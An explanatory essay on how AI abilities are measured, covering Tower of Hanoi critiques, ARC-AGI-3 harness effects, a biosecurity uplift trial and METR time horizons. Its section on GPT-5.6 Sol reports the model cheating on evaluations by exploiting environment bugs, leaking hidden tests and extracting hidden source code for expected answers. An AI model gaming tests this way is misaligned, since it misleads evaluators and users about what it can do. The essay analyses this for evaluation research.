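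### Objections to the test

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, argued that the test had confused reasoning with the ability to produce very long answers. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so listing the moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and for 13 disks about 82,000, which is over the limit. Models also sometimes stopped on purpose. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

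The token limit can't explain the failures with eight disks, because a list of 255 moves needs only about 2,550 tokens. In an early version of the reply, Lawsen assumed that the models had to write out the whole list again after every move, which would have made them run out of space after six or seven disks, almost exactly where accuracy collapsed. Commenters pointed out that the models did not do this, so Lawsen corrected the calculation and suggested instead that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

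His objection to River Crossing was more damaging. The boat held three people in all but the smallest puzzles, and a puzzle with a three-person boat has no solution for six or more pairs. The original study included these unsolvable puzzles and counted the models as failing them.

The Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, so Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a short Lua program that would print the moves instead of listing them directly. He reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but said he had run too few trials for strong statistical evidence.

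### Replies and replications

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, removing the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They argued that their main findings still held, since the models had failed on much smaller puzzles. The first mistakes also came early, typically around the 40th or 50th of 255 moves in the eight-disk puzzle.

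Individual moves seem to have become less reliable as the puzzle grew. Even rare slips add up over a long list, and a model that gets each move right 99% of the time will get through 255 moves only about 8% of the time. But a constant rate of slips doesn't fit the results. A first mistake around move 50 suggests an error rate of about 2% per move, and at that rate a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only about 53% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it. Claude also sometimes made over 100 correct moves with ten disks, yet went wrong before the 50th with twelve.

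Their evidence about supplied methods is weaker for Checker Jumping than for the Tower of Hanoi. The Tower of Hanoi method prescribes every move, but the method they supplied for Checker Jumping was a search that tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so a model following it would still have had to explore a lot.

Other researchers tested the length explanation. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports Tower of Hanoi tests with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, so the length of the list was apparently not the main problem. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two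 copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle with only four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

These results count against the claim that Gemini failed only because the answers were too long. They are less informative about whether it failed because small errors accumulated, since one bad batch of moves still ruined the whole attempt. They also come from only ten attempts at each puzzle size.

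Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini could reliably solve a River Crossing puzzle with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. The solution takes 197 crossings but very little planning, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until everyone is across. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, a far smaller puzzle but one with very few solutions.

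All these scores come from models released in 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better.

### Listing the moves and writing the program

The experiments asked for different things, and the models' results depended on which:

| What the model had to produce | Disks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every move, in one answer | 8 | DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% (Shojaee and colleagues) |
| A few moves at a time | 8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro failed consistently (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues) |
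| A program that prints every move | 15 | Several models had very high accuracy in a small test (Lawsen) |

Listing every move and stating a procedure that solves the puzzle are different abilities, and neither guarantees the other. A child might move eight disks correctly without being able to write a program, and a programmer might write the program but make a mistake when copying out the 255 moves by hand. We can test whether a model has each ability, and the question has a definite answer once we fix the number of disks, the conditions and the required success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently could state a procedure for 15 disks but could not list every move for far fewer, at least under the conditions tested. These results are compatible, although people described one as a success and the other as a failure of reasoning.

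The remaining disagreement is about which ability matters. Shojaee and colleagues compare the case for using programs to a student's complaint about having to do integrals by hand when software could do them. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. Shojaee and colleagues add that solutions to these puzzles probably appear in the models' training data, so a model may be able to write the program from memory. That is a good reason not to treat the program as evidence that a model can work out a method for an unfamiliar puzzle, but the model can still state a correct method for this one, since the program works for any number of disks.

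Later researchers have divided the task further. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a model receives the current position, the previous move and a simple rule, and produces only the next move and the resulting position. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The setup solved the puzzle without errors, as the title says, and by the formula above, a puzzle needs at least 20 disks to take over a million moves. But software had to pass each new position to the next request, so we could credit the success to the model or to the model and the software together. A prompt in *LEAD* (2026) likewise gives a position partway through the puzzle and tells the model that it need not solve the rest.

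Another version, in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), asks for the first 30 moves of a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled disk labels and gives the model a formula for which disk to move. The model has to write the number of each move in binary and find the last 1, whose position from the right identifies the disk. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the twelfth move is of the third-smallest disk. Someone could follow this formula perfectly without knowing why it works, or understand the puzzle well without ever having seen the formula.

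### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin offer a way to decide which failures count against a model. On their account, a model can do something if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A model tries to do a task, in their sense, if the best explanation of its output is that it was aiming at that task. They do not assume that the model has intentions.

They test this by checking whether the output changes only when the question changes in a way that matters to the task. The same check exposed the model that got a sum right by coincidence. To evaluate an ability, they would ask a model many questions under several sets of conditions and discard every output that was not an attempt. The model has the ability if it reliably succeeds in the remaining attempts under at least one set of conditions.

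Suppose we ask a model for every move with ten disks, and it writes 30 moves and then says the pattern continues. It was probably not trying to list every move, so we should discard that answer. If it instead writes a long list and puts a large disk on a small one at move 45, it apparently tried and failed. The early mistakes that Shojaee and colleagues found are therefore much harder to excuse than the answers that stopped short. The impossible River Crossing puzzles give no evidence either way, because no model could have solved them.

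The test itself is harder to apply to long answers. Adding a disk would be a relevant change, and calling the pegs A, B and C would be an irrelevant one. But Harding and Sharadin require the output to stay the same after an irrelevant change, and a model that makes mistakes at unpredictable places would probably go wrong somewhere else after the pegs were renamed. Read literally, the test would then count its first answer as a non-attempt, and we would discard the failures we wanted to count. A more sensible test would check whether the model still produced a list of moves for the right number of disks. Harding and Sharadin say their test is only one way to make the idea precise. They also advise caution about any ability that a model tries to use only on a narrow range of questions.

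A model that never tries raises another difficulty. Suppose developers train a model so thoroughly to be brief that no prompt will make it write more than 100 moves. It might still be true that it would list all 1,023 correctly if it tried, but most people would say that it can't. Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case, in which training prevents a model from ever attempting hate speech. They suggest requiring that the model be reasonably likely to do something that would lead to success. The brief model then lacks the ability, because it is not at all likely to write a list that long.

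### Fair comparisons

People often judge these failures by comparing models with humans. The psychologist Gary Marcus's *Guardian* article about the Apple study is titled "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do". But a child usually has a wooden set, which shows where every disk is and makes it obvious when a move breaks the rules. The models had to keep track of the disks in text. An adult who had to write out 255 moves without a set might also make a mistake, and few people would conclude that the adult can't reason.

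The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone (2020) argued that comparisons between humans and machines should allow for such differences. As Harding and Sharadin explain, testing two systems under identical conditions can be unfair, because those conditions may hinder one more than the other. They apply this to comparisons between models too, and would give each model the prompt that suits it best. The requirement that the model be trying is meant to exclude prompts that contain the answer.

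The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf use the term "anthropocentric bias" for two mistakes of this kind. One is overlooking obstacles that make a language model perform badly at something it can do. The other is denying that a model is competent because its method differs from a human's, for example by insisting that it can't add unless it carries digits. The first mistake is relevant to the Tower of Hanoi, but an obstacle excuses a failure only if it contributed to it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues made the conditions somewhat more like the child's by starting each request from the current position, and Gemini still failed with eight disks.

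### Can every failure be excused?

A model's defenders can use the distinction between competence and performance to blame every failure on some new obstacle. If no possible failure could count as evidence against a claim of competence, the claim would give us no information about what the model will do.

The best answer is that researchers can test an excuse by removing the supposed obstacle. If the length of the answer caused the failures, shorter answers should fix them, but they did not for Gemini. If models failed on large River Crossing problems because the puzzles were impossible, a bigger boat should fix those failures, and it did. Someone who proposes a new obstacle after every failed prediction is no longer making a testable claim.

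It also helps to say in advance what a competent system would have to do. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) choose a rule, generate problems of increasing size that depend on it, and write each problem in more than one way. A competent model should be right at every size and in every version. A finite test can therefore refute a claim of competence by finding failures, but can't prove one.

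Their problems are about people standing in a line. For a chain of length n, the model reads n − 1 statements in random order, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and then has to answer a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. In the second version of each problem, some statements use the opposite wording, such as "Bob is behind Amy", and all the statements are in a new order. The line, the question and the correct answer stay the same.

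Accuracy is the percentage of questions that the model gets right. Invariance is the percentage of pairs in which it gets both versions right or both wrong. With a chain of 1,024 people, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had an accuracy of 76.0% on the original versions and an invariance of 67.0%. So in about a third of the pairs, a change that made no difference to the correct answer changed whether GPT-5 got it right.

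An invariance of 67.0% is also worse than it looks. If a model answers at random but favours one answer, its two answers will often agree by chance. Jiang and Zhai correct for this with the formula

κ = (invariance − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which gives 0 for a model that agrees with itself only as often as chance predicts, and 1 for one that always agrees with itself. GPT-5 scored 0.16, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 61% of pairs.

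A model with high invariance can still be consistently wrong. With 2,048 people and little reasoning, the later model GPT-5.4 had an invariance of 82.5%, but its accuracy was only 64.5% on the original questions and 53.0% on the reworded ones. Guessing would get about half of the questions right. The share of pairs in which both answers are correct is therefore a useful measure. With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly, but it answered both versions correctly in 56.8% of pairs.

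The choice of words can change which model scores higher. Across all sizes up to 1,024, GPT-4.1 got 93.1% of the original questions right when they used "in front of" and "behind", compared with 81.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. With "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 fell to 70.9% and Qwen rose to 86.2%. GPT-4.1 answered yes to 78% of the left-and-right questions, although yes was correct for only half.

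GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which could reasonably excuse its result. Jiang and Zhai tested the effect of reasoning on GPT-5.4. With no reasoning, it got 77.1% of the original questions right across sizes up to 1,024. With the most reasoning, it got 99.9% right, and its invariance was 99.4%. The GPT-5 result is therefore good evidence about GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but weak evidence about what it could do with more.

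With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 still got only 65.0% of the reworded questions right at 2,048 people, compared with 94.0% of the original ones, and none of its answers ran out of space. Jiang and Zhai had also changed how they presented the problems at this size, so the length of the chain may not be the only cause. But both versions used the same model and settings and described the same line of people, so length and settings alone don't explain why the rewording made such a difference. Someone who says the wording itself is the obstacle is claiming only that GPT-5.4 can order people when the statements use certain words.

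A model can also answer the questions correctly without working through the chain, because the person at each end of the line appears in only one statement, and that statement is enough to tell which end they are at. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that the model can reason in many steps. The failures are ambiguous too, since the model may have trouble finding the right statement among more than a thousand, or using it once found.

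## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: whether the software around a model counts as part of it

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing that day, scored 62.7% with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another. The model and the games were the same, so most of the difference comes from the harness. To say how good Astra is at these games, one has to decide how much of the harness to count as part of Astra.

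### The games and the scoring

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small video games that the player has never seen before. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, describes the games in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and presses one of up to five keys, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to discover both by acting. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed.

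A player's score depends on how many actions it needs:

level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

If a human needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1% for that level. The human figure comes from the upper-median performer among people who finished the level. Only actions that affect the game count, so reasoning between moves does not lower the score. Later levels count for more.

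Because of the squaring, a player who uses 1.4 times as many actions as the human baseline gets only about half marks. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above average human performance. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model it had tested scored 0.50%.

### Two ways of remembering a game

A language model's weights do not change while it plays, so it can use what it has worked out about the game only if that information is included in its next input. The harness controls what is included.

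ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward any notes it writes, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses "compaction", which shortens a long conversation so the model can keep using its earlier work.

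OpenAI had already found that these features matter. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) examined why the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so each turn the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so if the text lists every cell, the record could hold at most about 42 grids. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

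ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting hardly affected results with the Provider Adapter but affected them a lot with the Standard harness, where low effort did worse than none. Low effort may have done worse because a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model at low effort does some of its thinking in private and then loses it. ARC Prize doesn't offer this explanation, and it may be wrong.

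The better score also cost less to obtain, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

### Which score to compare with other models

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because every model gets the same interface. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. It treats the Provider Adapter as a separate test of how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

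OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. Its results table listed this score beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from the official harness. According to a footnote, Astra ran with two settings changed, neither change being specific to this test.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that 99.9% and 7.8% are not results of the same test, and that the fair comparison for Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still an enormous improvement. Sol's 38.3% with the two settings was measured under conditions closer to those for Astra's 99.9%, but it comes from the public games, while Astra's score comes from a separate set that ARC Prize keeps mostly private. ARC Prize now says in its testing policy that the public games are the harder ones for ARC-AGI-3, so the real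 gap between the two models with these settings may be smaller than those figures suggest.

However, giving every model the same interface can still favour some over others. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept in the conversation, and deploys them that way in its own products. A harness that deletes the reasoning therefore tests them in conditions they weren't trained for, and may handicap them more than it handicaps a model that writes fuller notes. The Standard scores are good evidence of which model performs best with that interface, but weaker evidence of which is best at learning unfamiliar games.

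### Help from outside and help from the model itself

ARC Prize originally kept harnesses off its official leaderboard. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued that an AGI would not need task-specific "handholding", and supported this with an experiment. Researchers built harnesses while looking at three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried them on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. In another game it scored 0.0% both ways. The harness apparently contained a strategy that helped in some games but not others, so a high score with it partly reflected its designers' ingenuity.

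That is a good argument against harnesses of this kind, but it doesn't apply to the adapter. The adapter's memory features were not built for these games, and the 99.9% score is on games the public can't see. The adapter also gives Astra back material from Astra's own earlier turns, rather than advice about how to play.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted a distinction like this after OpenAI published its July results. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings open to every user of a developer's interface. He admitted that this creates "a potential parity issue", since companies offer different settings, and thought it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with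 labels.

Even if special harnesses are excluded, a developer could prepare a model for the benchmark by training it on thousands of imitation games. The benefit would then be in the weights and would raise the score with either harness, so comparing the two harnesses can't detect it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper counts such training as overfitting too.

Some harnesses clearly add something of their own. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. Astra built maze solvers and other tools for particular games, and ARC Prize says these results show the combined performance of the model and its tools. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia, but gives no details of how the harness works. If the report is right, a good enough harness can hide most of the difference between two models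 whose scores are far apart on the Standard harness.

### Where the model ends

Harding and Sharadin divide identifying a model into two steps. The first is to choose a level of abstraction. They identify a language model by its parameters and architecture and ignore the hardware, because people rarely say that GPT-4 can do something on one set of chips but not on another. The second step is to choose a boundary. They draw it tightly around a core function that takes a list of tokens and scores every token in the model's vocabulary on how likely it is to come next. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the procedure that picks the next token from those scores.

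With this boundary, Astra was the same model in both of ARC Prize's tests. It also can't play a game by itself, because it only outputs scores for the next token. Other software has to turn the grid into tokens, choose an output and send it to the game. So testing a model "without a harness" can only mean testing it with a fairly simple one.

Harding and Sharadin think the choice of boundary is largely a matter of convention, but they offer a rule. It makes sense to count a feature of the surrounding software as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation of that model, and as a condition of the evaluation if evaluators vary it. They add that very complex software, such as a system that chains together many calls to a model, may amount to a new model.

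ARC Prize varied how Astra's memory worked, so by this rule the memory features are conditions. The two scores then describe one model in two situations, just as a person might identify vases correctly in good light but make mistakes in the dark. For Harding and Sharadin, a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds when it tries, under at least one suitable set of conditions. Reliable success alone is not enough, because it could be a coincidence or come from memorised answers, but neither is likely to explain a score of 99.9% on games that Astra had probably never seen. On this account Astra can play these games, and its Standard score of 62.7% doesn't show otherwise. That score is still evidence on the narrower question of whether Astra can play them when it has to rely on its own notes.

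The rule's answer depends on which evaluations we include. If we include only tests with the Provider Adapter, the preserved reasoning is always present, so the rule counts it as part of Astra. If we include only tests with the Standard harness, the rule counts note-taking as part of Astra, and the system defined that way scores 62.7%. A single new test can also move the boundary, because a feature that was the same in every evaluation stops counting as part of the model once somebody varies it. This is odd if the boundary is supposed to be a fact about the model, but less odd if it is a convention for organising results.

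A developer can also move the boundary by hiding a feature. Outsiders who send requests to a commercial model can't see everything that happens before the reply comes back. If OpenAI made compaction automatic and gave users no way to turn it off, it would be the same in every outside evaluation, and the rule would count it as part of the model even though the weights hadn't changed. ARC Prize expected changes like this when it wrote the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. Its example was having a model write out its reasoning, which began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3 and was later built into OpenAI's model o1. So over time, the scores of models tested without special harnesses will come to reflect techniques that used to be part of harnesses.

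The rule also leaves open how complex software must be before it makes a new model. Preserving Astra's reasoning seems simple enough to leave it the same model, and Nvidia's harness may be too complex for that, but there is no obvious place to draw the line between them.

"Astra with the Standard harness at maximum effort" and "Astra with the Provider Adapter at high effort" each still have a definite score, whichever we call Astra. A company that plans to use Astra should look at the score for the set-up closest to its own.

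### Notebooks and memory

Philosophers had a similar debate about people long before language models. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can include things outside the head. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, who has an ordinary memory, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers held that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up. Their general principle was that a process outside the head is part of someone's thinking if we would call it that had it happened inside the head.

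They counted the notebook because Otto always has it with him, can easily find what he needs in it, trusts it without checking, and put the information there because he had accepted it. They did not think that every tool qualifies, and would not have counted a library book that he consulted once.

Astra's preserved reasoning meets these standards fairly well, since Astra produced it and the adapter makes it available on every turn. The notes in the Standard harness also do well, because they are always available and Astra chose what to write. The argument therefore suggests that ARC Prize tested two extended systems, and that the one with the fuller memory was better at the games. It doesn't favour one harness over the other.

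Clark and Chalmers could compare Otto with Inga because it was clear what was inside her head. The comparison is harder for a language model, because it is less clear what counts as inside. If only the core function counts, then nothing Astra learns during a game is ever stored inside it, whatever the harness, which makes this boundary awkward for a test of learning. Astra is then like Otto with no memory of the last minute, and the only question is how good a notebook to give him. We can still say that Astra can learn a game, but only if we mean that it does so when something else stores the results.

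The comparison with human players gives some support to the adapter, because a person playing ARC-AGI-3 remembers their reasoning from one move to the next. But ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, while Astra had notes with the Standard harness. Neither harness reproduces the human conditions exactly, but losing one's reasoning after every move seems a much bigger handicap than playing without a scratch pad.

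### Adding a person

The system being judged can also include a user. Harding and Sharadin point out that a model might be unable to create malware by itself even though inexperienced programmers can create it with the model's help. Conversely, a model may be able to answer questions that a particular user doesn't know how to ask.

This matters for judging whether AI gives people dangerous skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group, of 76, could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. Everyone first had four hours of training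 in using language models. They then worked alone on five laboratory tasks relevant to biosecurity, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

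The result is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

They therefore combined the evidence from all five tasks in a further analysis, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. It estimated that access to the models made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have reduced success, though the analysis put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. Participants with the models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. However, someone who fails an early step usually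 can't reach the later ones, so the steps are not independent and the count is weaker evidence than it seems.

Hong and colleagues cite Justen (2025), in which leading models of the same generation outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting procedures. The trial gives little support for the idea that a novice with such a model would perform like an expert, which those results alone might suggest.

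The boundary of the system was different in the written tests and the trial. A written test scores a model's answer to a question that an expert has phrased in the right technical terms. In the laboratory, the novice had to notice the problem, ask about it, judge the answer, and carry it out by hand. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because some of these skills are easier to learn by watching. Some of the difficulty came from the models, which often gave wrong technical details for one of the tasks. In the one task with enough successes to analyse, participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed.

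When the system includes a person, we also can't learn much about the model from the success rate alone. Four novices completed the sequence with the help of language models, but five completed it without them. The trial had a control group because measuring what the models contributed requires comparing the two groups. The harness results need a similar comparison. The adapter raised Astra's best score by 37 points, but Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with similar settings, so the adapter can't account for all of Astra's 99.9%.

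The trial is limited in other ways. It ran from June to August 2025, and the models were all much weaker than Astra, including GPT-5, which became available partway through. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since newer models make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. The participants were also novices. The paper cites other studies in which AI systems helped trained researchers work faster, and an expert who can spot a wrong answer may get much more from the same model.

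## Task length and research projects: what counts as success

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the group's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled humans typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The best models of early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR has reported horizons of both 11 hours and over 270 hours for one model from the same set of runs, depending on what counted as success.

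### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the result of each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience, times them on most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which we can write as

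P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as the tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 1/2.

The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

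The figure also depends on which humans METR times. They come to each task with little background, so someone who already knew the project would often finish much sooner. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam mentions an estimate that specialists could be up to ten times as fast. He compares METR's results with data from inside AI companies, where models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A tenfold difference between newcomers and specialists would explain only part of that gap, and Naam attributes much of the rest to real work being messier than METR's tasks. His OpenAI figure is approximate because it includes his own correction for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Still, METR has also found that models do much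 worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

Changing the tasks can change the result too. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, although neither model had changed.

### How often a model has to succeed

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, the longest METR had measured at the time. At an 80% success rate its horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Whether Opus 4.5 counts as a clear advance therefore depends on which success rate is used. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates over the years, but the gap between two particular models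 can still be much larger at one threshold than at the other.

Gary Marcus, the psychologist who wrote about the Tower of Hanoi results, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. Extending the curve shows how little the graph reveals about high reliability. For Opus 4.5, the two horizons imply that b is about 0.58, which would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds. That figure is an extrapolation far outside the range the two horizons cover, not a measurement. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

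The purpose of the measurement can determine which threshold to use. A programmer who can check a solution in ten minutes may be happy with a model that succeeds half the time, because each failure wastes only ten minutes. A company that lets a model change its payroll system unsupervised needs a much higher success rate. Retrying also helps less than one might expect from a 50% success rate. If each attempt at every task had an even chance of success, three attempts would solve seven tasks in eight, but a model like GPT-5 will fail about a third of the tasks near its horizon however often it tries.

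### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. On one task Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about hidden tests, and on another Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of its horizon depends on how we treat these runs:

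| Runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR normally uses the first method, but does not consider any of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the first figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview. The last figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

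Someone who wants to hand work to Sol should count cheating as failure. A program that passes its tests because the model has seen them may not do anything useful. But counting cheating as failure may underestimate what Sol could do, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on even without the loopholes.

Harding and Sharadin would probably discard the runs, since a model that aims to fool the scoring program isn't trying to do the task in their sense. Discarding them seems fair in principle, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The remaining runs may also be unrepresentative. If Sol cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise do, discarding those runs removes failures and makes the estimated horizon too long.

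Counting the runs as successes is hardest to justify. The horizon is expressed as the time humans spent doing the task. If a task takes a person 20 hours and Sol finds the answer in a file, the 20 hours don't measure how hard the file was to find. Finding a hidden answer is still a real ability, and a security researcher may want to measure it.

We can therefore use the purpose to choose a row of the table, but not to work out what Sol would have done without the loopholes. To find that out, METR would have to close them and run the tasks again. It concluded from other evidence that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. Part of that evidence was benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

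### Harder tasks and uneven units

Even models that rarely cheat have become difficult to measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, and Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest. Since May 2026, METR has warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

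METR published new results in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, citing MIT Technology Review, that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can check whether an evaluation is useful, so METR's researchers judged success themselves. This makes the test more like real research, but the result then depends on who the judges are.

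A longer list of tasks doesn't guarantee that human time is a good scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it rose only slightly between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human time may still be the right unit for estimating how much labour a model could replace, but it is a worse unit for measuring how fast models are improving.

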